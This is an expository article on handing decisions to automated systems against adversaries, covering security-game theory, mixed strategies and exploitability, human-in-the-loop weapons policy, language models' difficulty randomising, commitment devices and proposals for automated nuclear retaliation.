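# Delegating decisions to automated systems against an adversary

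## What it means to hand a decision to a machine in a contest

Delegating a decision to a machine means letting the machine make it, either outright or in practice, because people rarely reject its advice. Police forces, armies and companies all do this, often against opponents who gain from the machine's mistakes. Research on these contests draws on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others choose, and on studies of how people work with machines.

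Police at Los Angeles International Airport can set up checkpoints on the roads to the terminals and send dog teams through the terminals to look for bombs, but they cannot be everywhere at once. An attacker can watch them for weeks before picking a target. A program called ARMOR advises the police on where to go. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, treat this kind of contest as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy first and the other observes it before acting.

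A fixed patrol round is a poor strategy here because a patient attacker learns it; *A Stochastic Surveillance Stackelberg Game* (2023) gives this as the reason for randomising patrols. The police do better with a mixed strategy, a rule that chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose one schedule covers terminals 1 and 2, another covers terminals 2 and 3, and the police toss a coin each day to choose between them. Terminal 2 then always has a patrol, and terminals 1 and 3 each have a patrol on half the days, on average. The attacker can learn those frequencies by watching, but, as *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) points out, he cannot learn that way whether a patrol will be present at a particular hour.

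The attacker may have better technology than the police, such as cameras that log every patrol and software that searches the log for patterns. The capability gap is the difference in strength between the two sides' automated systems on the task at hand. One question is whether automating the roster leaves the police better or worse off against such an opponent. Another is whether officers and software together can form a procedure that he cannot exploit, even after studying it. The two questions can have different answers. A computer's roster may be better than a sergeant's and still have a weakness he can exploit, while a roster without one may still fail half the time if there are too few dogs.

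### Degrees of delegation

A machine can take over more or less of a decision. At the least, it can inform, as when software maps last month's incidents and the sergeant draws up the roster. It can recommend, by producing a roster for the sergeant to sign. It can act by default, sending the roster to the dog teams at five each morning unless the sergeant cancels it. Or it can act alone, redirecting the teams all day without asking anyone. Software that only informs or recommends is a decision support system, because a person still formally makes the decision.

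Military writers describe much the same range by the operator's place in a "loop" that runs from finding a target to firing at it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains the American terms, which are based on Pentagon Directive 3000.09. With a human in the loop, a weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, it engages by itself while an operator monitors it and can halt it. With the human out of the loop, it selects and engages targets without further intervention. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, which includes weapons that an operator can override. The Pentagon's main distinction is therefore between systems that recommend and systems that act unless stopped.

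A machine may be capable of more than its owners let it do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. They can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision on each engagement. An army that wanted to delegate more to such a drone might only need to change its orders.

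The opposite also happens when the rules reserve a decision for a person but the machine makes it in practice. Suppose the sergeant has two minutes to approve sixty assignments. She knows the state of the airport only from the software's map, and if she changes an entry and an attack follows, she will have to explain the change, so she will sign. Her signature protects the airport only if she would have refused a bad roster. A low refusal rate does not show whether she would, because the rosters may simply have been good, so one has to check what she does with bad ones.

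The same worry has come up in military practice. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not promise manual control. The Congressional Research Service explains this judgment as broad human involvement in how, when, where and why a force uses a weapon. The policy directive does not cover systems that are not weapons, so software that ranks targets for an officer to approve would seem to fall outside it, even though the ranking may determine who comes under fire. Just Security notes that in the war in Iran, AI already automated or advised on steps before and after the firing of a weapon.

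Part of the difficulty comes from overlooking that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard *Automation* (2003) defines automation as a device independently carrying out a function that a human formerly carried out, which covers only the replacement. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) made the broader point in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They split a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and a designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The sergeant who once walked the terminals now checks a screen. If she no longer gathers any information herself, she has little basis for questioning the machine's choice, even if the rules firmly leave the decision to her.

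People can make two opposite errors when a machine advises them. Automation bias is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, either by following its wrong advice or by missing what it does not flag. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than one's own judgment. Experimenters have measured both, and the rates vary a good deal by task. In a contest, an opponent can exploit either error. An attacker only has to fool the software if the sergeant accepts every roster, and he can go back to studying her habits if she overrides sound rosters to suit them.

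### Why an opponent changes the problem

In a contest, unlike in ordinary uses of automation, an opponent can influence where the errors fall. *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) illustrates the difference with two decisions. Someone without an umbrella who is deciding whether to go out needs to know the probability of rain and how much getting wet would matter. His decision does not affect the rain. A driver in a hurry who is deciding whether to speed needs to know the probability that police are nearby, but the police influence that probability by patrolling more when people speed and less when they do not. Tsebelis called the mistake of treating an opponent like the weather the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as though he were alone until he found a footprint.

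Treating an adversary's behavior as fixed can lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose that, compared with obeying the limit, a driver gains 1 by speeding unseen and loses 4 by speeding into a patrol. He is indifferent between speeding and obeying when the police patrol one-fifth of the time, since 1/5 × 4 equals 4/5 × 1. If the police gain 3 by patrolling when a driver speeds and lose 1 by patrolling when he does not, they are indifferent between patrolling and not patrolling when drivers speed a quarter of the time. These two frequencies form the equilibrium, the only pair at which neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone. If the driver's loss rises from 4 to 9, drivers in the new equilibrium speed as often as before, but the police patrol half as often, one-tenth of the time. Someone who assumed that the police would keep patrolling at the same rate would have wrongly predicted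 less speeding.

That result depends on the simplicity of the model. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990), Bianco replied that the model covers a single round, although the players meet repeatedly. The exchange also covered whether two players are enough. Even if both objections hold, the police still respond to what the other players do, unlike the weather.

*Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming*, an article in the *Australian Army Journal*, argues that most existing AI systems are built on methods designed for a single agent, which treat everything the agent did not cause as a chance event in nature. A machine that treats an enemy's movements as chance will not detect a change in the enemy's plan.

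Computer security draws the same distinction. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts "Murphy's computer", which has to work despite random faults, with "Satan's computer", which has to work while an intelligent adversary repeatedly arranges the worst failure at the worst moment. He took the second phrase from Anderson and Roger Needham. A fault that occurs once in a million random trials hardly matters on Murphy's computer, but an adversary who finds it can trigger it at will.

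Average accuracy and worst-case performance therefore come apart, and a small invented example shows by how much. An airport has two equally valuable terminals, A and B, and one patrol. In the past, 80 per cent of incidents happened at A. The police can follow any of three rules:

| Patrol rule | Incidents met if the past pattern continues | Attacks met if the attacker knows the rule | Exploitability |
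|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 80% | 0% | 50 points |
| A on 80% of days, B on 20% | 68% | 20% | 30 points |
| A or B by coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

Software that learned from the record and aimed for the most hits would choose the top row. A supervisor who checked its results would see it succeed four times in five and have good reason to trust it, until an attacker went to B. The coin toss is the maximin strategy, the one with the best worst-case expected result (game theory has a general method for finding it). Exploitability, in the last column, is how much worse a rule does against its most damaging opponent than the maximin strategy would. Against incidents that follow the old pattern, the coin toss does 30 points worse than the top row.

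The example is a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. Real security contests are seldom zero-sum, because an attacker may care about things that matter little to the police, such as publicity or the cost of mounting an attack. Korzhyk and colleagues describe a single guard protecting three targets that appeal equally to the attacker, though the guard values a capture differently at each. To keep the attacker's prospects as poor as possible, the guard should cover each target a third of the time. To guarantee herself the best result she can, she should cover them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. These aims coincide in a zero-sum game, but in other games someone has to tell the machine which one to pursue.

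That is a matter of judgment as Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) use the term in *Artificial Intelligence in War*. They separate prediction, which fills in missing information, from judgment, which decides what outcomes are worth. They expect automation to do best where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics, and to be risky where goals are clear but data are sparse, as in some targeting. An opponent can move a task from the safe group to the risky one. Once a system predicts well, he has every reason to do something that its training data do not contain. The essay is an argument from economics and military history, with no measurements of its own, but the two-terminal table gives a small example that supports it, because the data do not cover what the attacker at B does.

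Pentagon Directive 3000.09, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, requires tests of whether weapons work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Such a test is harder to pass than one that counts errors on past cases. It is also harder to design, because the testers have to think of the countermeasures first.

### Three ways better technology helps an opponent

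An opponent with better technology may use it to play more strongly, to learn more about the other side's decision process, or to tamper with that process's inputs and outputs. The coin-toss patrol shows why these uses call for different defences.

Stronger play means finding better moves from the same information. An attacker with a powerful planning program can work out which terminal is weakest on which day far faster than a person could. The program doesn't help him if the defender picks the terminal by coin toss, because each terminal then has a patrol half the time and neither is a better target. He hardly needs the program if the patrol always goes to A. Greater strength helps most when the defender's schedule has a weakness that is hard to find.

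An intruder can get better information from surveillance, a stolen copy of the software, or long practice against the same system. Patrol designers often assume the worst. *Who Let the Guards Out* (2024) describes models in which the intruder already knows everything about the patrol. If "everything" means only the probabilities, a patrol assigned by coin toss still stops him half the time. If it includes today's roster, he goes where the patrol is absent and succeeds every time. The police can therefore publish the odds as long as they keep the result of the toss secret.

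Tampering changes the decision itself. The attacker phones in a false alarm at A, the software sends the patrol there, and he walks into B. He may also corrupt the incident records from which the software learns, or alter the roster before it reaches the sergeant's screen. Randomising does not help here, because its guarantee assumes that the police make the choice themselves. The Pentagon's original Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, listed enemy cyber attacks alongside coding errors and malfunctions as causes of failure, the Federation of American Scientists reported. But attacks need different treatment from accidental failures, because two sensors that break down independently can check each other only if an opponent cannot deceive both at once.

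Having a person in the process may help or hurt, depending on how the opponent attacks. A sergeant might recognise a false alarm that software would accept as real. But she might also make a random roster more predictable by avoiding scheduling the same terminal two days running, a pattern that an observant attacker could use.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Game theory can prove that a strategy guarantees a certain result however strong the opponent is, provided the model has the options and payoffs right. Korzhyk and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is demanding. The defender generally does not know exactly what the attacker wants, and the attacker may not respond optimally, or may not watch the defender at all if doing so takes significant resources.

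Matches between machines, in games such as Go and poker, let researchers search for a system's weaknesses over very many rounds and measure how much each one hurts its results. They can show that a system that beats nearly everyone still loses to a particular strategy. How far these findings apply outside games is less certain. *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming* warns that such games have fixed rules, a known number of players and similar actions available to each, and that lessons from them may mislead in the field. In negotiation experiments between AI agents, unlike in Go or poker, both sides can gain from a deal. The bargains are usually simulated, but experimenters can vary the capability gap directly by giving one side a weaker model.

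Experiments on trust measure automation bias and algorithm aversion by giving people machine advice whose accuracy the experimenter knows. In most of them, the experimenter decides where the machine errs. An opponent would choose the errors that people are least likely to catch, so these experiments may underestimate how often people would miss errors in a contest. Wargames, in which people play out a conflict under an umpire, include an opponent and some of the pressures of an organisation. But they are expensive to repeat, and a result may depend as much on the scenario or the umpire as on the technology.

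Records of deployed security and military systems cover real opponents and real losses, but they seldom include a comparison group. If an airport introduces random patrols and no attack follows, the records look the same whether the patrols deterred someone or nobody was planning an attack. Successful deceptions leave clearer evidence, once the victim has discovered them and is willing to publish.

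## What game theory guarantees against a better-equipped opponent

Records and experiments cover only opponents that somebody has already faced. A theorem can also cover an opponent whose software nobody on the defending side has seen. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, applies to zero-sum games between two players. Write p for the first player's mixed strategy, q for the opponent's, and u(p, q) for the first player's average payoff when the two meet. The theorem states that

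v = max_p min_q u(p, q) = min_q max_p u(p, q)

where max_p means the largest result over every possible p, and min_q the smallest over every possible q. In the middle expression the first player announces her strategy, and the opponent then picks the reply that hurts her most. On the right the opponent announces first and she replies. Replying sounds like the better position, and when both sides must make fixed choices it often is. Once both can randomise, the two positions are worth the same amount, v, which is the value of the game. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, define a maximin strategy as any p that attains the first maximum. A player who uses one averages at least v, even if the opponent has a faster computer and knows p exactly.

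Exploitability has a formula in the same terms. Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, gives the standard version for two-player zero-sum games:

exploitability of p = v − min_q u(p, q)

This is zero for a maximin strategy and positive for every other strategy.

### A guard with two targets

Suppose a guard can cover one of two targets, worth 2 and 1, and an attacker chooses one to attack. If he attacks the uncovered target, she loses its value and he gains the same amount. If he attacks the covered one, neither gains or loses anything. If she covers the first target with probability p, she loses 2(1 − p) on average when he attacks the first and p when he attacks the second. Raising p reduces the first loss and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. That happens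 at p = 2/3, where she loses 2/3 on average whichever target he attacks.

The attacker can do a similar calculation. If he attacks the first target one time in three, she loses 2/3 on average wherever she stands. He attacks the less valuable target more often because she is usually at the other one. RAND's *The Compleat Strategyst* (1954), a primer that popularised game theory, contains a version with installations worth 3 and 1. There the defender should cover the more valuable one three times in four, and the attacker should go for the other just as often.

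A guard who always covers the first target loses 1 to an attacker who notices, so her exploitability is 1/3. Randomising can lower her worst-case loss, but only with the right odds. If she tosses a fair coin, an attack on the first target succeeds half the time and she loses 2 when it does, so her average loss is still 1.

The guarantee also limits only the guard's average loss. Under the 2/3 rule she can lose 0, 1 or 2 in a single attack, and a loss of 2 may ruin her. *The Compleat Strategyst* illustrates this with two bets that both average zero, one with stakes of 1 and the other with stakes of 1,000. A player with limited funds has good reason to avoid the second. Including the real harm of ruin in the payoffs corrects for this, but then one side's loss may no longer equal the other's gain, and the theorem may not apply.

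This suggests that people should decide what the targets are worth, and software should work out the odds and make each day's draw. *The Compleat Strategyst* argues that leaving the last step to chance is not irresponsible, because all the reasoning has already gone into the payoffs and the odds. It calls the chance device "an instrument of your will and not your master". Overriding individual draws undoes some of that reasoning because it changes the odds. Suppose that on half the days when the software sends her to the second target, the guard goes to the first because it matters more. She now covers the first with probability 5/6, and if an attacker goes to the second, she loses 5/6 on average instead of 2/3.

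### Which machines can randomise

People are poor at mixing deliberately. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) summarises laboratory studies in which a group's overall frequencies were often near the equilibrium while individual players departed from it. Professional tennis players and penalty takers, who play such games often and for high stakes, come closer to the equilibrium. An ordinary program with a random-number generator can mix without difficulty, but the same is not true of language models, the systems behind chatbots.

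Foster tested six of these models on a matching game. One player wins by making the same choice as the other, and Foster raised that player's prize for matching on one of the two options. In equilibrium the player should still choose each option half the time, because those odds keep the opponent from gaining by favouring either option, and the opponent's prizes have not changed. For the same reason, a heavier penalty left the drivers' rate of speeding unchanged in the earlier example. When the models reasoned before answering, all six favoured the option with the larger prize. When that prize was at its highest, they chose the option in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies, close to the 96 per cent of human subjects who chose it in the original study. In many of the replies Foster read, the model worked out the right mix and then gave reasons for a single choice.

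Giving the models the odds did not help by itself. When Foster told them to choose one option with a stated probability, they picked the likelier option almost every time. A model like this, told to cover the first target with probability 2/3, would cover it nearly every day and leave the guard with a worst-case loss close to 1. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, had found the same in earlier models, which nearly always answered "0" when asked to answer "1" 49 per cent of the time. Showing the models their past choices produced a new pattern. One of Foster's models, told to mix equally, chose each option exactly five times in all 48 of its ten-choice sequences, so an opponent who kept count would have known the last choice in advance.

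A tool that returned random numbers brought all six models within about three percentage points of the stated odds on average. But when the models also had to choose the odds, some did not use the tool. Foster estimated that an opponent who had learned a model's habits could earn about 4 to 14 per cent more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six. Against the other two, the estimated gain was indistinguishable from zero. Foster did not test these companies' strongest models, and calculated the opponent's results instead of using a live player. Still, a guard who already knows the right odds has no reason to let a language model choose them. Foster recommends prescribing the odds and supplying a source of random numbers.

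### When the opponent reads the draw

If the attacker can see each day's assignment before he acts, perhaps because he has broken into the guard's computer, he can always attack the target she leaves uncovered. Under the 2/3 rule, she covers the first target on two days in three, and he takes the second, so she loses 1. On the third day she covers the second, and he takes the first, so she loses 2. Her expected loss is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3, twice the most she could expect to lose under that rule if he couldn't see the assignment. If she covers the first target with probability p, her expected loss is 2 − p, so her best choice is now the fixed rule that was exploitable before, which is to cover the first target every day and lose 1.

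The theorem still holds, but like the coin-toss patrol, it depends on keeping each draw secret, though partial secrecy can be enough. If the attacker reads the draw on a fraction r of days and knows which days those are, the 2/3 rule loses 2/3 + 2r/3 on average. This is less than the loss of 1 from always guarding the first target as long as r is below one half. Above one half, the guard should stay at the first target.

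A stolen roster therefore doubles the attacker's takings under the 2/3 rule. Delegation can make the theft easier, since a computer that draws assignments a month in advance stores the whole month's roster. Drawing each assignment just before the shift, on a machine with no network connection, gives the attacker less to steal.

Even a small leak about where the guards are can greatly reduce a defender's payoff. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with four targets and two guards. Without a leak, the defender's best plan covers targets 1 and 2 on two-thirds of days each and targets 3 and 4 on one-third each, for an average payoff of 0. The defender can achieve this by sending both guards to 1 and 2 on two-thirds of days and to 3 and 4 on the rest. But an attacker who can see only whether target 1 is guarded then knows where both guards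 are, and the defender's average falls to −4/3. Varying which targets are guarded together, while keeping the same frequencies, raises it to −8/9. The best plan against this attacker always guards target 1 and randomises the second guard among the other three targets. Seeing target 1 then gives the attacker no new information, and the defender averages −1/3.

Computing such plans is hard in general. Xu and colleagues proved that a central step is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on every large case. The problem becomes manageable when only a few targets can leak.

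### When the model is wrong

Suppose the draws are secret but the second target is actually worth 2, and the attacker knows it. The 2/3 rule leaves that target open on two days in three, so the guard loses 4/3 on average when the attacker goes there. With the right values, she would have chosen which target to guard by tossing a coin and lost 1 on average. Her software would still report zero exploitability for its plan, because it calculates exploitability from the values it was given.

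The damage from wrong payoffs is limited. If every payoff in the model is within τ of the truth, any strategy's worst result is off by at most τ, and so is the value of the game. A strategy that is maximin in the model therefore has a true exploitability of at most 2τ. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) compares a bound of 2τ with the exploitability of computed strategies in the true game. For the guard, the error is 1, so the bound is 2, and the actual exploitability is 1/3.

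The bound does not cover an option that the model leaves out. If the list omits a third target worth 3, the attacker can take it every time, and the guard loses 3 each time. In the two-target game, an attacker who tricks the defender into recording a value of 1 instead of 2 gains 1/3 per attack without any better planning. A supervisor who approves the daily assignments will find neither mistake, because the assignments follow the intended odds perfectly. She would have to question the list of targets and their values, and ask whether an attacker could have influenced either.

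### When the game is too large to solve

For two-player zero-sum games, standard methods find a maximin strategy in time that grows only moderately with the size of the payoff table, but that table can be enormous. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, mention a toy poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting in which a player has more than 10^86 possible fixed strategies. Later methods avoid writing the table out, and Bowling and colleagues used one to very nearly solve a two-player form of poker that people play for money. That game has about 14 trillion decision points, counting symmetric ones once. The computation ran for 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 machines.

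The resulting strategy loses at most 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the unit of stakes) per hand on average. Someone who played perfectly against it for 12 hours a day over 70 years would still have a one-in-twenty chance of finishing behind. Seventeen years earlier, two specialists had thought it unlikely that anyone would ever solve a full-scale poker game. A contest that is too large to solve today may therefore become solvable later.

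The best strategy can also be hard to calculate even when there are few targets. Mattsson and colleagues describe a defender who divides many units of different strengths between two targets. Her best strategy depends on whether she can split the units into two groups of equal strength. Thirty units can be divided in about a billion ways, and the general problem is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose answers are easy to check.

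When nobody can calculate the most damaging reply to a system, developers often test it in matches instead. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that matches against fixed opponents can reward programs that exploit those opponents' particular flaws but can be exploited themselves. Systems trained this way can play at a high standard and still be far from a maximin strategy.

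### Mixed motives and more players

Outside zero-sum games, a maximin strategy still guarantees a player at least its worst-case payoff, because the calculation assumes the worst regardless of what the opponent wants. But the opponent may not want the worst for the player, and then a maximin strategy can miss a better result. *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming* gives the prisoner's dilemma as an example. Two prisoners each serve one year if both stay silent and two years if both testify. If only one testifies, he goes free and the other serves three years. Testifying is the maximin choice because it limits the sentence to two years, but if both prisoners testify, each serves twice as long as if both had stayed silent.

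In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium strategies are also maximin strategies, so software that finds an equilibrium also finds a strategy with the maximin guarantee. In other games the two can differ, as they did for the guard, whose odds of covering each of her three targets depended on her goal. An equilibrium strategy can then lose its protection too.

In a zero-sum game, private information never lowers the value of the game to the player who receives it, but in other games it can. Mattsson and colleagues construct a game that is not zero-sum, in which a defender may guess a hidden fact or decline to guess, and a wrong guess is disastrous. Without help, she declines, the attacker plays his best move against that choice, and her payoff is 3. If an AI system that knows the fact can tell her privately, the attacker expects her to guess correctly and changes his move, and her payoff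 falls to 2. She would be better off if she could convincingly commit to going without the advice.

With three or more players, a player is protected if one opponent changes strategy, but not if two change together. In one such game, three people each call heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays 1 to each of them. If all three toss fair coins, each breaks even on average, and nobody can gain by changing alone. If two of them secretly agree to always match each other's calls, the third differs from them half the time and loses 1 per round on average. She can treat the pair as a single opponent and apply the theorem again, but her guaranteed average is then −1 per round instead of 0.

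Finding an equilibrium is also harder when a game has more than two players or is not zero-sum. Ganzfried notes that the problem is then PPAD-hard, which means researchers know of no efficient general method and doubt that one exists. Ganzfried's test case is a three-player poker game with a five-card deck and one round of betting. Each player has only 20 distinct situations in which to make a decision, yet Ganzfried knew of no exact algorithm that could solve the game. Ganzfried's new method found an approximate equilibrium in which no player could gain more than 0.0016 by changing strategy alone.

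To measure how stable a set of strategies is, some researchers add up what each player could gain by changing strategy, while others take the largest single gain. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (2026) uses the largest because the sum can stay the same while one player's gain doubles. For example, if the possible gains change from 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, the total is still 1.2, but the first player can gain twice as much.

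### Playing safely or exploiting a weak opponent

A guard who follows the 2/3 rule loses 2/3 whether the attacker is brilliant or foolish. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on training a program to adapt to its opponents, notes that equilibrium play is generally safe but may miss gains when the opponent errs systematically. Suppose the attacker has chosen the first target 80 per cent of the time in the past.

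| Chance of covering the first target | Expected loss if the habit continues | Worst expected loss | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The middle row is a compromise. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) formalises it as a safety budget, which lets a program adapt to its opponent as long as its worst expected result stays within a fixed distance of what it could have guaranteed. A guard with a budget of 0.13 could go as far as the middle row. Another method plans for an opponent who follows his observed habits with some probability and otherwise does as much harm as he can. According to *Safe Equilibrium* (2022), this method can greatly reduce a player's exploitability while giving up only a little of the gain from the opponent's errors. The trade-off is worse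 in the two-target game, where moving from the bottom row to the middle one gives up 0.28 of expected gain to remove 0.20 of risk.

An attacker can also fake a habit. While the guard follows the 2/3 rule, he gains 2/3 on average from either target, so he loses nothing by favouring the first for a year. If she responds by always covering it, he switches to the second and gains 1. This is easier against a machine that learns from his record, particularly if he has a copy and can see when it has been fooled. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) addresses part of the problem by checking each planned response against the most damaging reply in the full game, so the estimate of risk does not depend on the learned model of the opponent.

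Some mistakes reduce the attacker's own gain, and a guard can exploit those more safely. Suppose there is a third target worth 1/2, which the guard leaves uncovered under her best plan. An attacker who hits it gains 1/2, which is 1/6 less than the 2/3 he would have averaged at either of the others. The next day she can cover the first target with probability 5/6, accepting a worst-case loss of 5/6, and her expected losses over the two days still total no more than twice 2/3. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) credits Ganzfried and Sandholm with this approach, which relies on what they call gift strategies. If an attacker fakes a habit without making such gifts, the guard can't take this extra risk and keep the same guarantee.

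For repeated zero-sum games, *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) proves that a player can exploit weak strategies with essentially no expected risk by combining maximin play with a method that learns from past rounds. Language models were less careful in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025), where even the stronger models stopped randomising when they faced weaker opponents. The proofs for repeated games require enough rounds to learn from, so a guard who expects one serious attack in ten years has little reason to depart from the 2/3 rule.

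## When committing to a machine or taking its advice helps and when it backfires

A guard who follows the 2/3 rule neither loses nor gains if the attacker learns it. This is because, as Conitzer (2016) explains in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, the best strategy to commit to publicly in a two-player zero-sum game is a maximin strategy. In other games, a player can do better by committing to a strategy and letting the opponent see it. A machine can help her do that, even if it is no cleverer than she is.

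### The value of being unable to switch back

*PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012), an article on the US Coast Guard's patrol-scheduling program, illustrates the point with a small game. The leader chooses a row and the follower chooses a column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 3, 1 | 5, 0 |
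| Leader plays b | 2, 0 | 4, 2 |

If the leader and follower choose at the same time, the leader should play a, which gives her 1 more than b whichever move the follower makes. The follower can work this out, so he plays c and she gets 3. If she can commit to b before he chooses, he plays d, which gives him 2 instead of 0, and she gets 4.

She can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy. If she plays a with probability x, the follower averages x from c and 2(1 − x) from d, so he plays d as long as x is below 2/3. She then averages 5x + 4(1 − x), or 4 + x. She earns 4.5 with an even mix, and can get as close as she likes to 14/3, or about 4.67, by playing a just under two-thirds of the time. At exactly two-thirds, the follower is indifferent and may play c.

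She always wants to break the commitment. If the follower plays d because he expects b, she can switch to a and get 5 instead of 4. Conitzer notes that in a game with the same structure, merely stating a plan achieves nothing, because the follower expects her to back out. He plays c, and she is back to 3. A program that plays b whatever anyone says later solves this problem, even if it has no skill, provided the follower knows that she can't stop it.

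A supervisor who can override the program can destroy this advantage. Suppose the program plays *a* 60 per cent of the time, giving the leader an average payoff of 4.6, and the supervisor changes half of its *b*'s to *a*'s because *a* always has the higher payoff. The leader's average rises to 4.8 until the follower notices that she now plays *a* 80 per cent of the time. He then switches to *c*, and her average drops to 2.8, which is less than she would have had without the program.

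A follower who learns the commitment by watching, as attackers do with patrols, can only estimate it. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) shows that the advantage of the ideal commitment can vanish when the follower has seen only a limited number of rounds. In the game above, suppose the follower watches ten rounds and assumes the frequencies he sees are the true ones. If the leader plays a 66 per cent of the time, he will see it seven or more times with probability 0.54 and wrongly switch to c, so she averages only about 3.6. If she played a only 40 per cent of the time, he would seldom make that mistake and she would average about 4.3. A commitment that the other side has to infer should therefore be well away from the point at which the follower would switch.

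### Schelling's threats and automated retaliation

The economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) gives the classic account of why giving up a choice can be an advantage. In his example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now bring his total cost above $20,000, so a seller who knows about the bet can only take the offer or leave it. However, the commitment holds only if the third party refuses to release the buyer, and the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet.

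Some of Schelling's examples are machines. Trucks carried signs saying the driver did not control the alarm and lock. Banks put time locks on their vaults, so a robber gained nothing by threatening a clerk who couldn't open the vault.

A threat to retaliate is harder to make believable, because carrying it out after the opponent has attacked may only add to the damage on both sides. Schelling's answer was to give the opponent the last clear chance to avoid disaster. For example, if one driver is visibly going too fast to stop, the other has to give way to avoid a crash.

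Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) argue in *Out of the Loop* that a leader could make a nuclear threat more credible, including one made in support of an invasion, by activating an automated launch system. Using nuclear weapons against a country that can strike back is close to suicidal, so a leader who has to give the order may well refuse. A computer does not take retaliation into account unless someone programs it to.

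The older case for automation is that a surprise attack might kill the leaders before they could respond. The Soviet Union built a system for this, called Dead Hand or Perimeter. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and found no working link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to an official in a protected bunker, who made the final decision. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, argued that the United States might need its own system because new weapons leave so little time to decide. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) quotes their description of an AI system with "predetermined response decisions". Lowther and McGiffin (2024) returned to the proposal in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. A reply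 in War on the Rocks, the magazine that had published it, called such a system "a recipe for disaster" and said they had misjudged the threat and expected too much of automation.

No state is known to have used an automated launch system to coerce another, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested their argument with surveys. In the first, 800 British adults read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or aircraft. They then read a second version with an explicit nuclear threat. In half of these versions Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other half a computer would. People who read about the computer put the chance of a launch about 12 percentage points higher. Of this group, 20 per cent strongly opposed defying Russia's warning, compared with 11 per cent of those who read about Putin.

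The results for Members of Parliament were less consistent. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports that MPs were nine points more likely to support backing down when the threat was automated, but did not, on average, consider a launch more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated system. In every version with an explicit threat, respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on. The surveys therefore measured how people react to a commitment they have reason to believe.

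In practice, a state would find it hard to convince others that it had handed a launch decision to a machine. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that leaders dislike giving up control and that a state would have a reason to bluff, since bluffing could bring the leverage without the risk. The state could prove its claim by opening the software to inspection, but an enemy might then find a weakness in it. Police can publish their patrol odds without this problem because the draw stays secret. A state that wants others to believe in its machine has to reveal the trigger, which an enemy would want to fool. Hackers might also set off a launch or prevent one.

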